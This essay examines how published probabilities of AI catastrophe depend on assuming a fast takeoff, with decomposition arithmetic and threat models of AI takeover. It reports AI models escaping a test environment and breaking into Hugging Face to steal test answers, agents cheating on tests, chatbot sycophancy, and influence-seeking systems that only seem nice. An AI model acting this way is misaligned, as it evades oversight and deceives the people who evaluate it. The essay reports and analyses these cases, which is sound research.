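# How much estimates of AI catastrophe depend on assuming a fast takeoff

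## What takeoff means and what the published probabilities measure

AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have published many estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe: human extinction, a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own, or some other permanent loss of human control over the future. These estimates, which people in the field call "p(doom)", range from under 1% to near certainty. Part of the disagreement is about alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and part is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

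A fast takeoff lasts somewhere between a few days and about a year, too short for governments and companies to respond in their usual way. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over several years before it is far beyond human ability, which is still quick by ordinary standards. Evidence for a slow takeoff should greatly lower estimates that are high mainly because people expect a fast one, but it should hardly change estimates based on the difficulty of alignment. Telling these estimates apart requires checking what each author means by "takeoff" and "doom", because both words are used in several senses.

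### Jumps, steepness and feedback

Discussions of takeoff often merge three questions: whether AI ability jumps, how steeply it rises, and whether AI research done by AI makes each gain speed up the next.

Progress is continuous if it makes no large jumps above the earlier trend, however steep it is. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives a numerical example. Suppose that training ever larger models is enough to reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything), but that this takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, while the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33.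 Ability rises smoothly throughout, but the second threshold takes only about three times as much computation as the first, so developers who are scaling up quickly could get from one to the other in a year. The wait before the first threshold might still be very long. "Slow takeoff" therefore doesn't describe when powerful AI will arrive, although the post's author admits to having understood it that way for years.

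An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid acceleration when AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. It is the best-known route to a fast takeoff, but steep progress does not require it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even without a software feedback loop, and even if computing power stops growing in the near term. A sudden jump in capabilities could also happen without any AI redesigning itself. The explainer *What are the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion, and a hard takeoff?* gives the example of a "sharp left turn", AI safety researcher Nate Soares's term for what happens when a system quickly learns to apply its abilities across many fields.

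AI can also speed up its own development without causing a fast takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might automate its own development. In some runs, AI goes from fully automated AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies down, and AI reaches superintelligence only after more computing power becomes available. The outcome depends largely on whether AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than good ideas become hard to find.

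The answers to the three questions tend to go together. If AI cannot improve itself far through software alone, for instance, further improvement requires new chips and power plants, so it takes longer and the economy changes more visibly along the way. But two people who agree on one question can still disagree strongly on another. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, both expected very fast change eventually, but they disagreed about whether it would be sudden and come from a single system improving itself.

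### Christiano's output-doubling test

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that many later authors adopted. According to the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow under this test if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, the world economy takes more than two decades to double, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would already be transforming the world before the strongest ones existed.

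The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same words differently in his book *Superintelligence*. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what Christiano calls slow and much of what he calls fast would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Christiano's test has the advantage that an economist could apply it after the fact. But it can classify a takeoff as slow even when AI output triples every year, as Christiano showed in a comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In his example, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit and human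 output grew a little, so the economy slightly more than doubled, which makes the takeoff slow by this test.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. Total output has grown by only roughly half in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the curve is just as smooth as before. Christiano also thinks the same events could count as fast or slow depending on how AI research is valued against other mental work, and most of the probability he gives to a fast takeoff lies close to the boundary. A related worry in the post itself is that AI could advance gradually as a technology but barely show up in economic statistics until it was about to overtake everything else.

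### A continuous takeoff that is still quick

Tom Davidson built the most detailed early model of such a takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report is now a historical document, but it shows step by step how progress can be very fast without any jumps.

Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. His best guess was that training the 100% AI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training the 20% AI, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the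 algorithms that run on it.

Larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms close that gap. In a rough calculation where AI gives no help with research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, and closing the gap takes eight years. In Davidson's full model, AI does a growing share of software and hardware research and also speeds up the wider economy that funds that research. With his best-guess inputs, the time falls to about five years. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, the median was about three years.

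He expected clearly superhuman AI less than a year after that, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and the efficiency of AI software was already doubling roughly once a year. He was far from sure of any of this. He personally gave a 10% chance that the step from 20% to 100% would take less than about four months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years.

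Davidson assumed that AI ability improves smoothly with research effort, and that developers get to human-level AI by scaling up and refining existing methods. His model therefore can't be used to refute the view that a new kind of AI will appear and leap ahead, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought might happen. Davidson's median year for human-level AI was 2043, but AI Futures Project found that newer data on computing power and algorithms move the same model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

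Whether Davidson's median case is a fast or slow takeoff depends on the starting point. If we start counting at human-level AI, as Bostrom did, the takeoff lasts less than a year, which is fast. But AI would already have been transforming the economy for about three years when it reached human level, which is what people usually mean by "slow". Davidson chose the earlier starting point because he thought the more important disagreement was about how AI would get from weaker but already very influential systems to human level.

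### Larsen's objection to "fast" and "slow"

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks these difficulties are reason enough to stop using the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He finds both concepts unclear and Christiano's line between them arbitrary. In the discussion under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term*, he points out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and that people don't agree on when a takeoff begins or ends. He also suspects that the terms carry other assumptions. Someone who hears "slow takeoff" may assume that the public will recognize the danger or that alignment will be easier, but neither follows from the length of time alone.

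Larsen prefers to name two milestones and estimate the time between them. He particularly cares about the time between senior government officials realizing what is coming and the arrival of AI systems that could take over the world if they tried. Another commenter in the same discussion was content to keep "fast" and "slow" as the ends of a scale, as long as nobody treats them as two separate categories. That seems workable for describing the general direction of an argument, but not for comparing numbers, which is hard to do without specifying milestones as Larsen does.

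His colleague Eli Lifland does forecast this way. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that his median time from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff, to superintelligence is two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten. Such a median can't be found by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland's median dates are about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for AI that beats top experts at basically all mental work, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years. The wait for the automated coder and the wait from then until the more capable AI both have a long tail of very late outcomes, so the median total wait is longer than the two medians added together.

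### What a probability of doom is a probability of

Estimates of catastrophe have a similar problem, starting with what counts as a catastrophe. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that "p(doom)" could refer to the probability of an AI takeover, of human extinction from any cause, of extinction caused by AI, or of the loss of everything valuable. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and people could die in an AI-assisted war that no AI started. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, summarises a complaint by the writer Isaac King that some people also count only harm from misaligned AI, while others include deliberate misuse.

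One person's probabilities can vary greatly depending on the event being estimated. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists Christiano's estimates as 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Two people who quoted the first and last figures could seem to disagree. Readers also differ on which events count as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but even these respondents, who use the word often, did not agree on its meaning.

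Published probabilities also cover different time horizons. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models will never become human-level AI, but that whatever eventually does will be hard to align. Such a person could consistently give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. Someone else might give a low probability for both dates, and the two would disagree only about 2100. Some authors count from an event instead of using calendar dates, as Christiano did with his ten years after powerful AI, and that event may be two years away or fifty.

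Estimates also differ in whether they assume that advanced AI will be built. An unconditional estimate of the risk by 2050 includes the chance that nobody builds it by then, so it will be lower than an estimate that assumes somebody does, perhaps much lower if the author expects AI to arrive late. Two authors with the same view of alignment can publish different numbers for this reason alone.

An author may also be predicting what will happen after governments and companies have reacted, or what would happen if they did not. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) lists many estimates, one of which, according to a footnote, covers 30 years and applies only if governments do not strongly regulate AI. An author who expects a slow takeoff, with years of warning and a vigorous response, may give a low probability because of that response, while thinking the technical problem is as hard as a pessimist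 does.

Finally, some authors report the probability their own reasoning suggests, and others move that figure towards the views of people they respect. In *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on how to make such guesses, the speaker asks listeners to come up with their own number first and leave aside how to combine it with everyone else's. Authors often don't say which kind of figure they are publishing. Moving estimates towards other people's views brings them closer together, so a survey of adjusted estimates would understate how much the authors' own reasoning differs. Separately, forecasters also correct for the limits of their own models. For example, AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in less than three years, and that he raised it to 60%, mostly because the model left out things like the automation of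 chip production.

### Leaving out fast takeoff and ruling it out

An author who writes "I am not assuming a fast takeoff" could mean that the argument for danger holds whether takeoff is fast or slow. The author's probability of catastrophe then covers both cases, weighted by how likely the author thinks each is. An author who assumes takeoff will not be fast is giving a conditional estimate of the risk if takeoff is slow. The two estimates are easy to confuse because neither author mentions an intelligence explosion in the argument.

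MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the software feedback loop out of one of their main arguments to show that progress would be very rapid even without it, but they do not predict that the loop will fail to appear. Christiano is the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, so readers may take his estimates for estimates of the risk in a slow takeoff. But by his own test he gave fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018 and later 40–50%, as he wrote under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. His overall probability of an AI takeover is therefore an average over fast and slow takeoffs, and his probability for a slow takeoff alone could be noticeably lower.

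Estimates of catastrophe from people who write mostly about fast takeoffs can cover slower ones too. *AI 2027* depicts a takeoff that lasts months, but Lifland, who co-wrote it, told Filan that he also finds slower takeoffs plausible. He spends less time on them because they are sometimes harder to analyse and because people will have a chance to deal with them later.

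## The arithmetic that links takeoff to the probability of catastrophe

An overall probability of catastrophe is an average of the risk with a fast takeoff and the risk without one. Let f be an author's takeoff weight, the probability the author gives to a fast takeoff. Let a be the author's probability of catastrophe if a fast takeoff happens, and b the probability if it doesn't. The overall probability P is then

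P = f·a + (1 − f)·b

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it applies to anyone with consistent beliefs, including people who have never put a number on f. But P, a and b must all refer to the same event, time horizon and conditions.

The term b covers both a slow takeoff and no takeoff at all. Suppose someone estimating the risk by 2050 gives 10% to a fast takeoff by then, 40% to a slow one and 50% to neither. If they think a slow takeoff carries a 30% risk and no takeoff carries none, b is only about 13%, because in more than half of the cases without a fast takeoff, nobody has built the dangerous AI yet. For an estimate that assumes somebody does build it, b is much closer to the risk in a slow takeoff.

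### Ruling out a fast takeoff

An author who becomes certain that takeoff won't be fast sets f to zero, and P becomes b. P then falls by f·(a − b), which is large only if the author had expected a fast takeoff and thought it much more dangerous than the alternative. Most authors put a above b, since a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, but they disagree about how far above.

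Here are two invented authors, whose numbers match no real person's:

| | f | a | b | P | P with fast takeoff ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Author B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.80 |

Author A's total probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.22. Author B's is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.935. Ruling out a fast takeoff takes 7 points off A's estimate and 13.5 off B's, which is about a third of A's estimate but only about a seventh of B's. B still thinks catastrophe is 80% likely without a fast takeoff, though a reader could easily conclude that B's pessimism depends on one, because B probably writes about little else.

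Evidence about takeoff rarely settles the question, so it usually changes f by less. If B's takeoff weight fell from 0.9 to 0.5, B's total would fall by 0.4 × 0.15, or 6 points. Changing f alone can never move an estimate by more than a − b, which is the change from complete certainty of a fast takeoff to complete certainty against one. That limit is 15 points for B and 35 points for A. An argument about takeoff speeds therefore matters more to A's estimate than to B's, although B is the one who expects a fast takeoff.

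### Splitting the gap between two authors

A and B are 71.5 points apart because they disagree about f, a and b. Working out how much each disagreement contributes is an old problem in the study of populations. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It calculates how much of the difference between two groups' death rates comes from one group being older, for example, and how much comes from people of the same age dying at different rates. In the takeoff problem, an author's f corresponds to the share of old people in a population, and a and b correspond to the death rates of the old and the young.

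Kitagawa multiplied the difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates. With only two categories, the part of the gap that comes from takeoff is

(f of B − f of A) × the average of A's and B's values of a − b

A's value of a − b is 0.35 and B's is 0.15, which average to 0.25. The difference in f is 0.7, so takeoff explains 0.175 of the 0.715 gap, or 24%. The other 0.54 comes from the conditional estimates, with about 0.29 from the disagreement about b and about 0.25 from the disagreement about a. In this example, the largest part of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens if takeoff is not fast.

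We average because the answer otherwise depends on whose conditional estimates we use. If A adopts B's takeoff weight and changes nothing else, A's estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.465, which closes 34% of the gap between them. If B adopts A's weight, B's estimate falls from 0.935 to 0.83, which closes 15%. The same change in f moves A's estimate more because A sees a bigger difference in danger between the two kinds of takeoff. The average of the two percentages is the 24% above, allowing for rounding.

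Kitagawa also had a version that shows this dependence as a third component, an interaction between the two differences. Starting from A, changing f alone adds 0.245 and changing the conditional estimates alone adds 0.61. These sum to 0.855, which is more than the whole gap, and the interaction term of −0.14 brings the total down to the gap. This version is more informative but harder to report, because it doesn't give a single number for takeoff.

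The order in which factors are removed can greatly change how much of the gap each one appears to explain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three AI labs that either race or coordinate, with a baseline catastrophe probability of 75% if they race and 6% if they coordinate. Removing the labs' contest for a prize from the racing case first lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. The average over both orders of removal is only 69%, so removing the contest last must close a bit under half. Someone who reported only one order could therefore truthfully attribute either nearly all of the gap or less than half of it to the contest.

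The averaged figure for the takeoff part, 0.175, can be read as the amount by which the gap between A and B would shrink if both moved to the midpoint of their takeoff weights, 0.55. The remaining gap would be 0.54. If they instead learned the truth about takeoff, the change would depend on what they learned. If both ruled out a fast takeoff, the gap would still be 0.65, a reduction of less than a tenth. If both became certain of a fast takeoff, it would fall to 0.45, a reduction of more than a third.

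### Points, ratios and odds

The calculations above measure the gap in percentage points, but other measures are also reasonable. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes a multiplicative version that Kitagawa proposed in 1964. It splits the ratio of two rates into factors and again treats the two groups symmetrically, using a geometric mean. B's probability is 4.25 times A's. Adopting B's takeoff weight multiplies A's estimate by about 2.1, while B's estimate is only about 1.13 times what it would be with A's weight. The geometric mean of those factors is about 1.54, so the difference in takeoff weights accounts for 30% of the ratio on a logarithmic scale.

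Odds are often a better choice for probabilities near 0 or 1. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A's odds of catastrophe are about 0.28 to 1 and B's are about 14 to 1, so B's are about 51 times as high. If either author adopted the other's takeoff weights, their odds would change by a factor of about 3. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from their conditional estimates. Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up, and on this log-odds scale the difference in takeoff weights accounts for about 28% of the gap.

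So takeoff explains between 24% and 30% of the difference between A and B, and neither figure is uniquely correct. Probability and log-odds can diverge much more when an author is nearly certain. Going from 99.9% to 99% lowers the probability by only 0.9 percentage points but divides the odds by about ten. Log-odds suit questions about how strong the evidence would have to be to change someone's mind, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. For deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, the difference in probability is usually more relevant.

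### What a single total leaves open

The calculation needs three numbers from each author, and most authors publish only P. AI Impacts keeps a table of published estimates, mostly single totals for various events and dates. Two of them are for the same event, an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans strategically. Nate Soares gave it 77% in 2021, and Joseph Carlsmith gave it more than 10% in 2022. We can't tell from those two totals how much of the gap comes from takeoff.

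Two totals alone don't determine how much of the gap between them comes from disagreement about takeoff. Suppose the invented authors A and B agreed about the conditional risks, with a at 0.98 and b at 0.10. A would reach a total of 0.22 by giving a fast takeoff a probability of about 14%, and B would reach 0.935 by giving it about 95%. Takeoff would then explain the entire gap. If they instead agreed on the probability of a fast takeoff and disagreed only about the risks, takeoff would explain none of it. The takeoff part can even be negative, if the more pessimistic author thinks a fast takeoff is less likely than the other author does.

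A total near 0 or 1 is more informative about how much an estimate depends on a fast takeoff than a total of 40%, which is compatible with almost any degree of dependence. Since a can't be more than 1, b must be at least (P − f)/(1 − f). Someone who puts catastrophe at 99% and a fast takeoff at 80% must therefore put the risk without one at 95% or more. Near-certainty of catastrophe can depend heavily on a fast takeoff only if the author is also nearly certain of a fast takeoff. Similarly, someone who puts catastrophe at 5% and a fast takeoff at 50% can't put the risk in a fast takeoff above 10%.

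A second number, the risk given a fast takeoff, helps, but only partly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI systems would cause human extinction by working against humans. He set no date and assumed no additional effort from people focused on the long-term future. He also guessed at a 70% chance of "doom", maybe more, if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. If "doom" means the same event, he can't have given such a jump more than about a 14% chance, because 14% of 70% is already about 10%. If he gave the jump a 5% chance, the risk without it would be nearly 7%. If he gave it 10%, that risk would be a little over 3%. He said that he endorsed the 70% even less than most of his numbers, since he had no clear picture of what such a world would look like.

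A jump within a week is also a much narrower condition than a takeoff lasting up to a year, and moving the cutoff for "fast" changes f, a and b even when the author's views stay the same. Someone might give 10% to a takeoff of under a month, with a 90% risk of catastrophe, 20% to one of between a month and a year, with a 60% risk, and the remaining 70% to slower takeoffs, with a 20% risk. The total risk is 35% under either definition of "fast". If "fast" means under a month, ruling out a fast takeoff lowers the estimate by about 6 points. If it means under a year, the estimate falls by 15 points. Two published values of f may therefore not measure the same thing.

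### Where takeoff and alignment overlap

Even all six numbers would not fully separate the effect of takeoff from that of alignment difficulty. The takeoff part of the gap is a difference in f multiplied by a − b, and a − b is itself largely a judgement about alignment. Takeoff speed hardly matters to someone who thinks alignment is impossible, and so puts both a and b close to 1, or to someone who thinks it is easy and may put both close to 0. It matters most to people who think alignment is a hard problem that a few more years of work might solve.

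Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, holds a view of this kind. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he said that developers could probably solve alignment with a decade of careful work and the help of trustworthy AI researchers, but certainly not in three months. I don't think his estimate can be separated into a part that depends on takeoff and a part that depends on alignment, because the danger he sees in speed is mostly that it leaves too little time to solve alignment.

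In the interview, Kokotajlo also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the US and China make a verified deal to ban intelligence explosions and spend roughly a decade on the transition. His team puts the chance of such a deal, or something like it, at 5–20%. The 15% is a risk given a slow takeoff, but it isn't b, because it assumes that governments slowed the takeoff on purpose, with open research and the option of pausing for longer. If takeoff were slow only because AI research turned out to be hard to speed up, companies might still be racing and keeping secrets, and his estimate could be much higher.

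*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise treats the length of takeoff as something the labs partly choose. In the baseline, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and labs that coordinate stretch it to 69 months by cutting research to almost nothing. In a variant where takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the racing risk is still 75%, because the calibration holds that figure fixed. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show how much safer a naturally slower takeoff would be.

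Another difficulty is that one belief can raise f, a and b together. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario that was common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago, especially in Yudkowsky's work. A small team builds a system that needs very little computing power and improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Without a technical breakthrough, the system does not intrinsically care whether humans live or die. Someone who expects this kind of AI has reason to expect both a sudden takeoff and severe misalignment.

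Suppose Author B holds this view and then learns that powerful AI will come from gradually scaling up familiar methods in enormous data centres. B's takeoff weight falls from 0.9 to 0.2. If nothing else changed, B's total would fall to 0.83. But B might also decide that familiar systems are easier to align, and lower a to 0.8 and b to 0.5. The total would then fall to 0.56. Under Kitagawa's method, takeoff accounts for only 42% of the whole fall, although a single discovery about how AI will develop caused all of it.

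The method can't detect this because it only does arithmetic on the numbers before and after. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that Kitagawa's split and several similar ones in biology and economics follow from the rule for the change in a product. He argues that such a split describes a difference, and has causal meaning only with further assumptions about what would stay the same if one part changed. Here, one would have to assume that authors who changed their minds about takeoff would keep their conditional estimates, which is false for B.

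Checking whether it holds for a real author requires looking at the reasoning behind the numbers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It distinguishes root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were settled. One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about, among other things, how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. In the formula, speed belongs to f and recovery belongs to a and b. But LeCun also expects gradual development with countermeasures along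 the way, so part of his confidence about recovery may come from his view of speed. If so, some of the disagreement that the arithmetic assigns to the conditional estimates is really about takeoff.

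## Why speed changes the risk, and what risk remains without it

Most of the reasons for thinking the risk of catastrophe is higher with a fast takeoff (a) than without one (b) are about a shortage of time. Some AI companies share this worry. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that alignment research and society can keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, 2026). But extra time helps only if people use it well, and some catastrophes don't require a fast takeoff.

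### Less time to find and fix failures

To fix a fault in an AI system, developers have to notice it, work out what causes it, change the training, and check that the change holds in situations they haven't tried before. If this takes two months, a four-month takeoff leaves time for two rounds of correction, and a four-year takeoff leaves time for 24. In the four-month case, developers may still be studying a fault in one model when their company already relies on a far more capable successor.

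Takeoff speed matters only if repairs can't speed up along with everything else. AI systems can write and run tests quickly, but some steps have to wait for a long training run or for a person to decide what behaviour is acceptable. For speed to matter, repeated correction must also be able to remove the fault.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it is. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI developers with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood every component, so they could learn from one accident what to change. AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares's example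 is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases that led to psychosis and suicide. If they are right, 24 rounds of repair might only produce a model whose faults are harder to find.

Others think the record is better than that. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum why they expected things to go well. David Johnston answered that language models had become easier to control as they improved, and compared GPT-4 with Tay, a much weaker Microsoft chatbot from 2016. But Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint could still hold, since a developer can make a chatbot's bad behaviour rare without understanding it. The two sides disagree about whether control without that understanding will be good enough for much more capable systems.

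### Safety lessons that stop applying

Developers can only test a safety method on the AI systems they have. For example, a method that relies on people checking a model's answers may work well until the model can predict what its checkers will accept well enough to give answers that only look right. If progress is gradual, developers may see their methods fail one at a time, in systems that can't yet do much damage. If progress is rapid, AI could exceed the limits of several methods before anyone retests them.

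"Defence in depth" combines several imperfect protections to maintain safety even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that its success depends on how correlated the failures are. Three protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one case in a thousand if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. A fast takeoff could make joint failures more common. But protections can also share a blind spot because their designers made the same mistaken assumption, and slower progress doesn't remove that blind spot.

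Gradual progress also doesn't help if the failure is invisible. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. A test that relies on how a system seems could then stop working without any change in its results.

Johnston's optimism depends heavily on there being no sudden change that breaks the methods that keep AI controllable, which he gave a 65% chance. He multiplied this by a near-certainty that developers would make at least a common-sense effort at control, and by a 70% chance that politics would also turn out well. The result was about a 45% chance of an acceptable outcome along this path, assuming AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) is developed, with no date specified. He added that some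 of the bad outcomes were unrelated to misalignment, that the world might also succeed by investing more, and that readers shouldn't take the numbers too seriously. The 35% chance of a break isn't the probability of a fast takeoff, because AI could also cross a threshold that breaks control methods during a slow one.

### Fewer warnings

An AI system can give a useful warning when it is capable enough to do something alarming but too weak to get away with it. The faster AI improves, the less time it spends in that range. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom the early view that the world would go from seemingly fine to lost without a meaningful public warning. According to the post, that view is now weaker, partly because takeoff may be slow.

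A warning of roughly this kind came in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's testing.

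A warning shot reduces the risk only if people draw the right conclusion from it and act in time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the properties that make this likely: the event should be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. A slow takeoff makes a timely warning more likely, but it can also make the warning less visceral, sudden and unexpected. People may get used to a series of small incidents, each only slightly worse than the last, and never become alarmed.

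Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the harm people see may stay small until it is overwhelming, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect people to be used to escape attempts by the time AI systems try a little harder to escape. They also doubt that a large shock would help. The COVID pandemic killed millions, and experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as its cause, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued around the world with few restrictions. Soares had already argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that such events would make little difference.

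People can also disagree about whether an event is a warning shot. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who said after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition comes before anything terrible has happened, so someone who isn't already worried can call the same event a minor bug.

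The Hugging Face breach drew a serious response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. In September, the sponsors of several state AI laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). *Warning shots* (2026), a post on the newsletter The Real AI, cites the rapid growth of concern since the start of the year as evidence that governments could act without a catastrophe.

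Still, the 1,200 employees asked for the ability to slow down later, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them don't want a pause. The breach is good evidence that alarming incidents can come before a takeover and that people notice them. Whether such incidents reduce the risk much depends on how people respond when slowing down would require a large sacrifice.

### One developer pulling far ahead

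The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in ability when progress is faster. If one company is three months ahead and AI ability, by some measure, grows 1% a month, its AI is about 3% more capable than its closest rival's. If ability doubles every month, its AI is eight times as capable. Other AI systems might not be able to stop a misaligned system with an advantage that large.

This route to catastrophe requires that rivals can't quickly copy or steal the leader's methods, and that better AI brings control over factories, weapons or governments. It also requires that the leader's AI is misaligned or that its owners misuse it. Otherwise a large lead might even reduce the risk, because a company that is far ahead can stop to fix problems without being overtaken.

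In his answer to Colbourn, Evan R. Murphy treated this as the more important effect. He put the risk of "massively catastrophic misalignment" below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic built AGI first and somehow prevented anyone else from building it. If a less cautious developer overtook them, or many others built AGI afterwards, he put it above 50% and perhaps at 75–90%. Both estimates assume that somebody builds AGI, and he gave no date. The estimates don't depend directly on takeoff speed, but a slow takeoff gives more developers time to catch up. If Murphy is right, that could cancel some of the benefit of the extra time.

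### Laws and institutions that lag

Legislators usually wait for evidence and then take months or years to draft and pass a law, so a takeoff of a few months could be over before they vote. An agency also has to hire people to enforce the law. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett described a hopeful scenario that depends on having enough time. In his scenario, no further jump in AI ability is much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers roughly know what is coming. Politicians then pass laws that let governments monitor computing resources and software before AI can take over, and companies spend many billions of dollars on safety to pass the audits.

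Governments can sometimes move faster. According to Nolan, in the two months before the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another model after officials examined its abilities. But these measures mainly restrict who can use a model, and an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company, using models it never releases. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

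Existing law isn't always enough. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that OpenAI's incident was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

Competition can also use up the extra time. The "Pacing the Frontier" text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves. If that doesn't change, competitors might keep racing throughout a four-year takeoff. A slow takeoff helps most if it also leads to an agreement, or to rules that bind all the competitors.

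### Less help from earlier AI

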